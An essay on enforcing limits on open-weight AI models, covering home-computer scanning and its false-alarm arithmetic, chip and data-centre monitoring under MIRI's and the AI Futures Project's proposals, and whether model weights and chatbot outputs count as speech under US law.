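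Fingerprints work less well on models than on photographs. Changing one number in a model with eight billion numbers completely changes its exact fingerprint. Home users mostly run compressed copies, which many people have made in slightly different ways, and some users fine-tune their copies. A list of fingerprints would miss any version its keepers had not already seen. A looser test that measures how similar two sets of weights are would catch more of the altered copies, but it would also flag some lawful models, since developers often build several models from the same ancestor and a ban might cover only one of them.

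The most thorough method is a forensic examination of a seized computer. An examiner copies the disk and looks for model files under any name, software that runs them, saved conversations and traces of deleted files. The same disk holds the owner's letters, photographs and medical records. Each examination takes a trained person's time, so the method cannot cover a whole population.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including search warrants for "properties, files, and computers." These warrants are meant for suspected researchers, who tend to keep notes and records of their experiments. Someone who only runs a model would leave less evidence to find.

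### Half a million false alarms

Suppose Congress required a scanner on 100 million home computers, 1 in 1,000 of which held a banned model. Suppose the scanner caught 99% of those computers and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest. These rates are invented, but they would be fairly good for a test that has to recognise altered copies.

Computers with the model: 100,000 × 0.99 = 99,000 true hits

Computers without it: 99,900,000 × 0.005 = 499,500 false alarms

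The scanner would flag 598,500 people. About one in six would have a banned model, and the rest would have done nothing illegal. False alarms would outnumber correct flags because far more computers lack a banned model than contain one, so even a small error rate would flag many innocent people.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. For half the flags to be correct, that rate would have to be about 0.1%. Exact fingerprints would produce far fewer false alarms, because two different files practically never share one, but they would miss the altered copies and so detect far fewer than 99% of banned models. Apple, which faced a similar trade-off, claimed that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year, partly because nobody would review an account until about 30 pictures matched. A threshold like that could miss a hobbyist with one small model, who may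 have only one file to match.

The scanner would also get worse as the ban succeeded. If only 1 computer in 10,000 still held the model, there would be 9,900 true hits and just under 500,000 false alarms, so about one flag in fifty would be correct. Somebody would still have to check each of them, which in disputed cases would mean examining the computer. A scan that seemed to spare people a search would end in hundreds of thousands of them. (Whether the scan is itself a search in the legal sense is a separate matter.)

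### Chips as controlled substances

The best-known plans do not include scanning home computers. After the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, critics called it Orwellian, and the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026) answered them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips.

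Alexander compares this to the American rules for controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also prove that their premises are secure. Pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. The rules annoy doctors and patients a good deal and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people hardly notice the system. Alexander expects chip factories to be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

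Alexander accepts that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models is a real loss of freedom, but he denies that it involves surveillance. He says people would lose these models because developers stopped making them, "not because anyone will check your computer to look for them".

The comparison fits the rules he describes. But American drug law also makes it a crime for users to possess a controlled substance without a prescription, and Alexander himself says the ban on cocaine led to raids without warning, stop-and-frisk searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. Plan A borrows the rules for factories and pharmacies but not the offence for users. His assurance therefore holds for Plan A as written, but it would no longer hold if Congress made it a crime to possess the model. Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban, which includes prison terms for individuals, could come much closer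 to the law on cocaine.

Plan A might also affect consumer hardware eventually. According to Alexander, it estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. The plan suggests capping production of consumer hardware, or redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI, if production looks likely to reach about twice its present level. Alexander expects it to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Either measure would limit what people can buy but would not require inspecting what they own.

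### Would governments watch data centres instead?

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn raises a different worry in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026). 1a3orn points out that Plan A would put optical taps in data centres, which governments could use to read what goes into and out of AI models. Without new open-weight models to run themselves, people would have to do nearly all their serious AI work on monitored machines, and Plan A predicts that the whole economy will run on AI. On this argument, the government would not need to search home computers, because everything of interest would have moved to data centres it could already monitor.

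Plan A does allow some use without records. Under "zero data retention", a company does not store what users type or what the model answers. 1a3orn cites three worldwide limits from the plan:

| Kind of use | Limit, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Consumer use with zero data retention | 100,000 |
| Use that may or may not leave a record, by chance | 100 million |
| Use with no promise of zero retention | 100 billion |

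If the world used all three allowances in full, one chip in a million would offer guaranteed unrecorded use, and about one in a thousand would offer at least a chance of it. The share of conversations that go unrecorded could be higher, because chatting with a small model takes very little computing power and most of the 100 billion chips would presumably go to industry. Still, 100,000 chips shared among a billion people is one chip for every 10,000 people, and 1a3orn notes that only fairly weak models would qualify. The plan has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the deal but, according to 1a3orn, almost nothing to make governments keep the privacy promise.

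Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replied under 1a3orn's post that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would see less of how they trained and regulated it. He agreed that governments might start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought this was true of the other plans too. He also said that Plan A would "still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with far more unrecorded use.

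If the plan can do without its most intrusive parts, keeping them requires a separate reason. That reason is that criminals could misuse powerful open models. Later in the discussion, one of the plan's authors accepted that dropping the ban would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually, and hoped that other defences would be ready by then.

Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, also objected that the taps would give the state tools for repression, and that the plan barely considers how the state might abuse them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government can already see what goes on in data centres, and that the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see as well. This answer is fair for training code, since publishing it lets outsiders check what companies are building, but it is weaker for private conversations. As one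 commenter told 1a3orn, the government can now compel a company to hand over recorded chats when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing. A permanent tap could also reach unrecorded chats, without the company having to hand anything over.

Alexander adds that personal use of AI is already less private than people think. OpenAI banned a user's account over violent posts, and about a dozen of its staff debated whether to tell the police. The company decided not to, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. He thinks Plan A, with its rule on zero data retention, might give some consumers more privacy than they have now.

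The hobbyist avoids all this as long as her own model is good enough. Few people run their own models as she does, and one commenter doubted that losing such models would matter much for privacy. 1a3orn compared such models to strong encryption, which protects everyone a little even though most people never choose to use it. If plenty of ordinary people run models privately, doing so is not a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes to fear the government can start doing it too.

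### What if training keeps getting cheaper?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their MIRI plan. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, and the plan cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep preventing the same models, governments would have to lower their limits at the same rate. MIRI would start by monitoring any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so after *n* years the limit would be 16 ÷ 3ⁿ H100-equivalents.

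| Years | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100-equivalents | Training that matches 10^24 operations at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

Nvidia's fastest gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, has about a fifth of the speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision, so by the fourth year a limit that began at half a million dollars' worth of chips would be down to a single gaming PC. Scher and colleagues write that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and add that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

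The 16-chip limit leaves a wide margin. Even on MIRI's optimistic assumptions, a group that stays under it would need about two years to complete a forbidden training run. A gaming card in the fourth year would need nearly as long for the equivalent run, even if its small memory were no obstacle, so the table does not mean that a gaming PC could train a dangerous model in the fourth year. By the sixth year, though, the card would need only about two and a half months.

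Progress on small machines may be slower than this. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so a threefold gain in a data centre may be a smaller gain on a desktop. But consumer chips are improving, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that new methods make it easier to train a model on computers in different places with slow connections between them.

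A treaty could come under strain even sooner. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries whose stock of chips keeps growing. The more chips they have, the faster one could secretly catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8. If this is right, governments would face pressure to make monitoring cheaper, and automated monitoring is usually the cheapest kind.

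### Restricting research to avoid searching homes

MIRI's solution is to restrict research that reduces the computing power needed for training. If nobody finds better methods, the limit can stay at 16 chips and home computers remain harmless. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about this restriction, but they give two reasons for it besides the steady yearly gains. First, a single discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. Second, researchers might find an entirely different approach that doesn't need many chips.

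Restricting research would move the monitoring from hundreds of millions of computer owners to a much smaller group. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the AI frontier. He would rely most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to find secret projects, and he suggests automated code review for organisations that have declared themselves. He also lists monitoring software on researchers' work devices, polygraph tests and sting operations. Most people would never encounter this monitoring, but those who did would have much less privacy than they have now.

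A research ban might not work, either. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, a cluster size he calls "effectively undetectable". He also expects AI systems to do much or all of this research within several years, and some of them may be small enough to run on consumer hardware. Officials would then have to worry about copies of a capable model as well as tens of thousands of experts. Those copies could be on home computers, so enforcing the research ban would lead back to the search it was supposed to avoid.

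Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and would make companies publish their research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* objected that somebody would then probably publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that restricting speech is generally bad. The author was still open to restrictions if the political will appeared. MIRI would limit what scientists may say in order to leave home computers alone, while Plan A would let them speak at some risk that enforcement will have to reach home computers later.

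Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and they suggest safeguards such as narrow powers, transparency and shared international control. Their argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is near and that a few people could control it. In his later paper, Scher warns more bluntly of political repression and "surveillance overreach" if governments adopt such methods carelessly.

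### Why old copies are a different problem

Neither MIRI nor the AI Futures Project proposes to search for models that people already have. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more computation than MIRI's draft would allow, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues say that stopping people from using these released models is not feasible. They would ban only modifications that involve more than 10^23 operations of further training. The hobbyist's fine-tuning at home would use about 1/200,000 of that.

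A ban on new training can work because a training run needs equipment that is scarce and hard to hide, and because officials can stop the run before any model exists. A ban on possessing old weights has neither advantage, because the files already exist and can be copied at almost no cost, with no factory for officials to inspect. The comparison with controlled substances fails here too, since a pharmacy's stock shrinks as it sells pills, while a person who gives away a copy of a model still has the original.

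Even so, a government might want a possession ban to deal with dangerous models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues accept that once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well, which "would require more invasive measures". This is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early. In July 2026, Alexander thought that open-weight models might match two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, within 6 to 12 months. The government had temporarily banned Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public. If open models catch up and those fears are justified, the most worrying files could be on private disks before any training limit takes effect.

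### Fear and uneven enforcement

A possession ban would also affect people whose computers are never searched. If the law defined forbidden models by what they can do, an ordinary owner could not easily tell whether her model was banned, and a cautious person would delete lawful models too. Surveillance can also deter lawful reading. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism after the public learned in June 2013 how much information the National Security Agency was collecting.

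Supporters of a ban would say that some of this fear is useful. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and companies tend to obey the law and investors would leave. By the same reasoning, a possession ban could get rid of most copies without any searches. But the people most willing to delete their copies would be those least likely to misuse them, and anyone who kept a copy could make any number of new ones.

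Police who could not check everyone would find most banned models by accident, on computers they had seized for other reasons. Most of the people charged would then be ones the police already suspected of something else, and a prosecutor could add the charge when the original case was weak. Possession laws can be enforced very unevenly. In 2020, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union found that police arrested Black Americans for marijuana possession at about 3.6 times the rate for white Americans, although the two groups used marijuana at similar rates. Scanning every computer would treat people more equally, but it would also produce the half a million false alarms.

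## Are model weights speech?

Courts have not yet ruled on whether model weights are speech. Around 2000, judges in three federal appeals cases treated computer code as speech, at least when people use it to explain ideas. Lawyers disagree about whether that reasoning covers weights, which nobody writes by hand and hardly anyone can read. Even if weights are not speech, banning a chatbot could restrict speech indirectly, because people read what chatbots produce and use chatbots to write.

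### Three cases about code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption method he called Snuffle, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. He described it in a paper and in two short computer programs. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, it told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995.

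In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the program text that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it restricted speech. The licensing rule failed because officials had almost unlimited discretion and rejected applicants could not go to court. The government had argued that it was regulating only what the code did. The majority replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not give officials the power to license talking. But the majority called its holding narrow and said that much software is surely not expressive.

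Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that encryption code was more like conduct than speech because most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and aren't interested in discussing how it works. Judge Bright, whose vote the majority needed, saw some validity in this and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then loosened its rules, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge, who ruled in July 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the opinion has no legal force, though other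 courts have often cited it. He thinks people have read too much into it. In his view, the case shows only that something can be speech even though it is code, a much weaker claim than the slogan "code is speech".

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. They let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but said that an electronic copy would need a licence if it included the restricted software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security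 could outweigh the interest in free exchange. The export rules had changed by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the new ones were valid.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued Eric Corley for posting the program on the website of his hacker magazine. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed with him that code can be speech. But it said that a program, unlike a recipe, can do its work after a single click by someone who understands none of it. The law Corley had broken targeted what DeCSS does, and the court compared it to a ban on selling skeleton keys, some of which happen to have slogans engraved on them. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order that forbade him to post the program or knowingly link to it.

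*Junger* and *Corley* still bind federal trial courts in seven states. They help a publisher of weights less than the slogan "code is speech" implies, because Junger won only another hearing and Corley lost.

### What a person can learn from code

One of the witnesses in Bernstein's case, the computer scientist Harold Abelson, explained the value of source code with an ancient method for finding square roots. To find the square root of *X*, make a guess, divide *X* by it, and take the average of the guess and the result as the next guess. Starting from 1, the method gives these guesses for the square root of 2:

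1 → 1.5 → 1.4167 → 1.4142

Abelson wrote a method for finding square roots as a program of about ten lines. Anyone who knows the programming language can read the program and learn to use the method by hand.

Before a computer can run the program, another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that operate the processor. Object code contains the same method, but few people could find it there. The Ninth Circuit panel expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, because Snuffle involved none, although Mark and Scher write that the court declined to protect it. The judges in *Corley* were more willing to treat object code as speech, and said that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. They also had evidence that experienced programmers can read object code and often do.

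Weights are harder for a person to understand than code. Suppose someone trained a small neural network on a million numbers and their square roots. It could learn to give nearly the right answers, but its weights would be a few hundred decimals such as 0.318 and −1.207. They would not spell out Abelson's method, and the network might use a quite different one. A person would have to run experiments on the network to find out how it worked.

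### The argument against protection

Rozenshtein and Mark and Scher argue along much the same lines, as does Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), which Rozenshtein wrote with two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody writes weights. An automated process sets them during training.
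2. Nobody can read them, including the engineers who built the model.
3. They therefore convey no person's message to anyone.
4. What they do is tell a computer how to turn an input into an output.
5. The First Amendment protects code when people use it to communicate, and people do not use weights that way.
6. Publishing weights is therefore generally conduct, like handing out a machine.

The fact that nobody writes weights by hand is, by itself, weak evidence that they aren't speech. Photographs are speech because someone chose what to point the camera at, even though nobody places the individual dots. Developers similarly choose the training text, often with great care, and which kinds of answer to reward.

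The more important point is that nobody can read model weights. The judges in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code because programmers read it. Rozenshtein illustrates the difference with a toy model. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the few lines of code that create it, but even a skilled engineer can make nothing of its weights. He acknowledges that people can study weights with sophisticated software. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, has advanced since he wrote, so this part of the argument may weaken with time. But studying weights with software is not the same as receiving a message from them, just as a geologist can learn from a rock that carries no message.

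The point about messages relies on a Supreme Court test for expressive conduct. Under the test, conduct counts as expressive if someone meant to convey a particular message and the audience would probably understand it. The test is less strict than it sounds, because the Court said in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group* (1995) that speech does not need a narrow, clear message. It noted that the First Amendment plainly protects Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". However, weights differ from Pollock's paintings in that developers do not publish them for people to look at.

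Weights must be almost purely functional for the argument to work, because merely being functional does not distinguish them from Snuffle. Rozenshtein supports the argument with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who objected to *Junger* soon after the decision. Kerr observed that the best way to teach someone how a padlock works may be to hand over the padlock, but a padlock is not speech. If an object counted as speech whenever people could learn about it by examining it, everything would be speech. The judges in *Corley* answered Kerr that code differs from a padlock because it uses a notation that people can understand. That answer works for source code, but by the same reasoning weights look much more like a padlock.

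Mark and Scher would protect other parts of a model. Engineers write, discuss and teach the programs that train and run it, so these programs resemble Snuffle. A law against publishing training methods would therefore raise a more serious free-speech problem than a law against publishing weights. This is a difficulty for MIRI's plan to restrict AI research, which Scher helped to write.

### The argument for protection

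*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, would give a language model's weights the strongest protection and the algorithms that run it less. He starts from the basic distinction in computer science between instructions and the data they work on. Algorithms are instructions, and courts have let the government restrict some instructions, such as those for making drugs or evading tax. He argues that weights are data, and that in a language model they represent an enormous collection of human speech.

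Paradis adds that developers use judgment in choosing the speech they train a model on. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would give noticeably different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Chinese authorities check the training data of Chinese models because they care which ideas the models express. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court said that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do much of the selecting and arranging. Paradis asks at what point turning speech into weights would remove its protection. To the objection that nobody can read weights, he replies that nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either.

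The comparison with a CD is weaker than it looks, because a CD plays the same song every time, one the musicians intended people to hear, while weights produce new text that depends on what the user types. They reproduce the books used in training only in occasional memorised passages. Paradis accepts that a language model abstracts its data far more than ordinary compression does and usually conveys no distinct idea, but he says existing doctrine gives no reason why this should matter. That may be right, but the doctrine developed around things that people made for other people to read, watch or hear, and a judge could fairly treat that as the reason.

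Much of this disagreement is about whether weights are instructions or data, and they seem to be both. They have the form of data, since a separate program reads them and does the arithmetic. But that program is short and can be almost identical for two models that behave very differently. The difference between a model that writes sonnets and one that writes computer viruses is almost entirely in the weights, so the weights function as written instructions do in ordinary software. Calling them data therefore does not settle what a government is regulating when it bans them.

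A more modest argument is that publishing weights spreads knowledge. Researchers who have a model's weights can test it, look for hidden flaws and check its developer's claims, much as they might with published measurements. Courts do protect scientific information, even when it is dry. Rozenshtein takes this objection seriously and concedes that weights are in a sense a compressed version of the training text, but he answers that people mainly use them to run the model, not to describe the world. That is true of most people who download a model, including the hobbyist with her coding assistant, but not of a laboratory that downloads the same file to study it. Nelson and the majority disagreed about the same problem in *Bernstein*, where Nelson considered what most recipients wanted the code for and the majority considered how cryptographers used it.

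The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, makes the broadest claim. In 2026 it applied the principle that "code is speech" to export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and led the company to shut both down. EFF argues that software is a means of sharing ideas and knowledge, and that people need access to it to speak freely. It accepts that real security risks may justify limited rules. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so EFF's argument is about access to a service. The argument also relies heavily on the 1990s encryption litigation, whose best-known opinion no longer counts as law.

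### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

The argument that a chatbot's output is speech is much stronger than the argument that its weights are, because the output is made of words that people read. But it is hard to say whose speech it is. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." The case later settled.

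The ruling was provisional. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Conway limited it with the words "at this stage", which left the company free to raise the argument again later. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. The settlement ended the case at that point, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

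Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett asked whether a platform that lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful has made an expressive choice, or whether no human has made one. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged Conway to look for human intent and argued that statistical text generation has none. FIRE, a free-speech group, objected afterwards that courts have long applied the First Amendment fully to new media, and asked for higher courts to step in quickly. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, criticizes judges for treating Barrett's questions as answers. He names two other 2025 rulings that relied on them, both about social media: *NetChoice v. Bonta* in the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina case against TikTok.

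Salib, one of the three professors who wrote against protecting weights, has also made the fullest argument against treating outputs as speech. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that outputs are not the protected speech of the model, the developer or the user. The model has no constitutional rights. The developer did not say what the model outputs, and often could not have. Salib's essay with Bloomfield and Rozenshtein gives the example of the western corn rootworm's mating behaviour, which ChatGPT can describe and OpenAI's engineers probably cannot. The user did not say it either, because people ask questions to learn something they have not already thought of. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's speech.

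Mark and Scher disagree about the user, arguing that a writer who uses a model to produce a pamphlet is speaking through it, even if she did not predict every word. Both views can be right about different uses. A hobbyist who asks a model for help with a story, then cuts half of its draft and rewrites the rest, has clearly written a story. If she asks it for the capital of Mongolia, the answer is not her speech in any natural sense.

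Barthold, of the think tank TechFreedom, thinks the search for a speaker is mostly unnecessary, because Americans have a right to receive information wherever it comes from. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The magazine in that case came from China, so the case has some relevance to the proposals against Chinese models. Barthold also argues that developers act as editors when they choose training data and set rules about what a model may say, and that some human choice in the process is enough.

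Salib accepts that people have an interest in reading what a model produces, but he thinks that interest gets much weaker protection. He says the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason to restrict a speaker who has no First Amendment rights. That language comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), which the government won against American academics who wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist it had refused to admit. But *Mandel* was an immigration case, and courts give the government unusual freedom to decide who may enter the country. *Lamont* seems a closer precedent for a rule about what people may read at home, although the Chinese magazine in that case had human authors, unlike a chatbot's answer.

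### Tools for speaking and reading

A right to read what a model writes would not automatically include a right to have its weights. Rozenshtein gives the example of a video game, which the government may not ban just because it is sold as unreadable object code. Games are protected expression, and the ban would stop people from playing them. By the same reasoning, he allows that a ban on weights could violate the rights of people who want to use the model, but he notes that most people use models over the internet and never need the weights.

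That reply works better for some bans than for others. If Congress forbade companies to publish a model's weights but let them offer the model online, people could still ask it questions, whereas a total ban would remove the online version too. The hobbyist would say that even the milder rule harms her, because she does not want a company to see her drafts. The *Bernstein* majority gave her some support by saying that the existence of other ways to express an idea does not excuse a licensing rule. But the majority was discussing authors who wanted to publish, and she wants to write in private.

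Salib proposes treating models as tools for speech, like loudspeakers or theatres. The government may regulate such tools more freely than speech itself, but not for every reason. For example, a city may limit a loudspeaker's volume, but it may not confiscate the loudspeakers of people who criticise the mayor. Salib and his two co-authors accept that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. They would uphold a rule against publishing weights that could help someone build a biological weapon, because it restricts weights based on what they can do.

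This position seems the most workable because it does not require a judge to decide what a list of eight billion numbers expresses. However, it depends a good deal on the judge's view of why the legislature acted, and a government that dislikes a model's political slant can usually point to something dangerous that the model can do.

In October 2026 Vagle argued that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts eventually decide that weights are speech. This is sensible on practical grounds. The *Bernstein* panel objected to a licensing system that gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no appeal to a judge. A legislature could avoid all three faults without much difficulty. If it left them in and a court later decided that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole system.

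### A book, a chatbot and a car

The table shows how far these positions differ by extending the reasoning behind each one to three cases that its supporters have mostly not discussed.

| View | Weights printed in a book | A chatbot's weights | Weights that only steer a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights are instructions to a machine | Not speech, unless the printing itself makes a point | Not speech, though users may have rights | Not speech |
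| A language model's weights represent human speech | Speech, if the model is a language model | Speech | Protected only as far as scientific data is |
| Code is speech | Speech | Speech | Probably speech |
| Models are tools for speech | Weak claim, because nobody can use the book as a tool | Some protection | No protection |
| People have a right to a model's output | Little help | Strong claim for users | No help |

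**The book** would be a large one. At 4 bits, each weight has one of 16 possible values and can be printed as a single character. A page holds about 3,000 characters, so the hobbyist's model would fill

8,000,000,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 2.7 million pages,

or more than 5,000 volumes of 500 pages. All of Snuffle fitted on fewer than four pages. A toy model with a million weights would fit in one volume, and a textbook might well print one to show students what weights look like. It is hard to imagine a court treating that textbook as anything but speech.

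The 1990s export rules exempted printed code, which is why Junger could send his chapter abroad on paper. Nelson took the exemption as proof that the government cared about working software and not about ideas. But officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that people could easily scan, and today a phone can scan a page in a second. If someone printed a dangerous model so that readers could scan it and run it, the paper would serve much the same purpose as a disk, only more slowly. If someone printed it to protest against a ban, Rozenshtein agrees that the First Amendment would apply to the protest, but he thinks the government could still win by showing an important reason unrelated to suppressing the protester's message.

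**The chatbot** is the hardest case, and some chatbots convey a message more clearly than others. The Chinese Communist Party has released one built to represent "Xi Jinping Thought". Its developers plainly meant it to convey a set of ideas, and an American who wanted to study those ideas could make a good argument from *Lamont*. A general assistant that can defend any opinion on request has less of a message of its own. If the hobbyist fine-tuned her model on her own stories and shared it so that other people could talk to her characters, she would have a better claim than most large developers, because she would have chosen and written all the new training text herself. But her model would still have all the original's capabilities, and a law against the original might cover hers for that reason alone.

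**The car** is the easiest case. Its weights turn camera images into steering angles, which go straight to the wheels. Nobody reads the output, so a right to receive information does not apply. Paradis limits his argument to language models and assumes that other models get whatever protection scientific data gets. The Second Circuit decided a fairly similar case in 2000, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, about a program that told people when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers advertised it as something to obey without thinking. The court held that instructions meant for people to follow mechanically were not protected speech, even though they appeared on a screen in words. The case for protecting steering commands is weaker still, because they never reach a person. Only a literal reading of "code is speech" would protect the car's weights, and the *Bernstein*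 majority refused to go that far.

Many new models do not fit clearly on either side. The same language model can answer a reader's question and, when someone connects it to other software, send commands to a bank's computer or a laboratory robot. Its weights are one file, so nobody can ban the part that sends commands without also banning the part that answers questions. The *Corley* judges faced a smaller version of this problem with DeCSS, which could both teach a programmer something and unlock a film. They asked which of these functions the law was aimed at.

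## What test would a court apply to a ban or a licence?

If a court accepts that model weights get some First Amendment protection, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule based on what a model can do, and the government often passes that test. A rule based on the content of a model's output would get strict scrutiny, which the government rarely passes. If developers need permission before they publish, the licensing system may have to meet further conditions, and a criminal ban must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. No court has yet applied these tests to restrictions on an AI model, although an export order against Anthropic nearly led to a ruling in 2026.

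### A burned draft card

In March 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. Congress had made it a crime the year before to destroy a draft card on purpose. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court assumed that burning the card was partly speech and upheld his conviction anyway. Under the test it set out, the government may restrict conduct that includes some expression if

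1. it has the constitutional power to do so,
2. the law serves an important interest,
3. that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression, and
4. the law restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

The third condition usually decides which kind of scrutiny applies. The government said it needed the cards to run the draft, and it would have lost O'Brien's card whether he burned it in protest or alone at home to light a fire. Under later cases, a law can meet the fourth condition even if a less restrictive measure is available, as long as the government would achieve less without the law.

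The judges in *Corley*, the case about the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS, applied essentially this test. The law met the third condition because it targeted what DeCSS does. The judges accepted that an order against posting the program also stopped people from reading it, but Corley had not suggested any way to prevent instant worldwide copying while restricting less speech. A publisher of weights would have the same difficulty, since anyone who can download a model to study it can also run it.

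Courts have mostly followed this approach since. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which a judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor. In 2015 a federal judge in Texas treated files for 3D-printed guns as speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and declined to suspend the export rules that kept the files offline.

Language models complicate this because their function is to produce text. MIRI's limit of 10^24 training operations depends only on the amount of computation, so a court would almost certainly call it content-neutral. A ban on models that can explain how to make a pathogen is harder to classify, because testers would apply it by reading the model's answers. Mark and Scher think that instructions for a biological weapon would still be speech, and that a court might well treat mandatory safety tests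 as content-based. They contrast such tests with the censorship built into DeepSeek's R1, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests.

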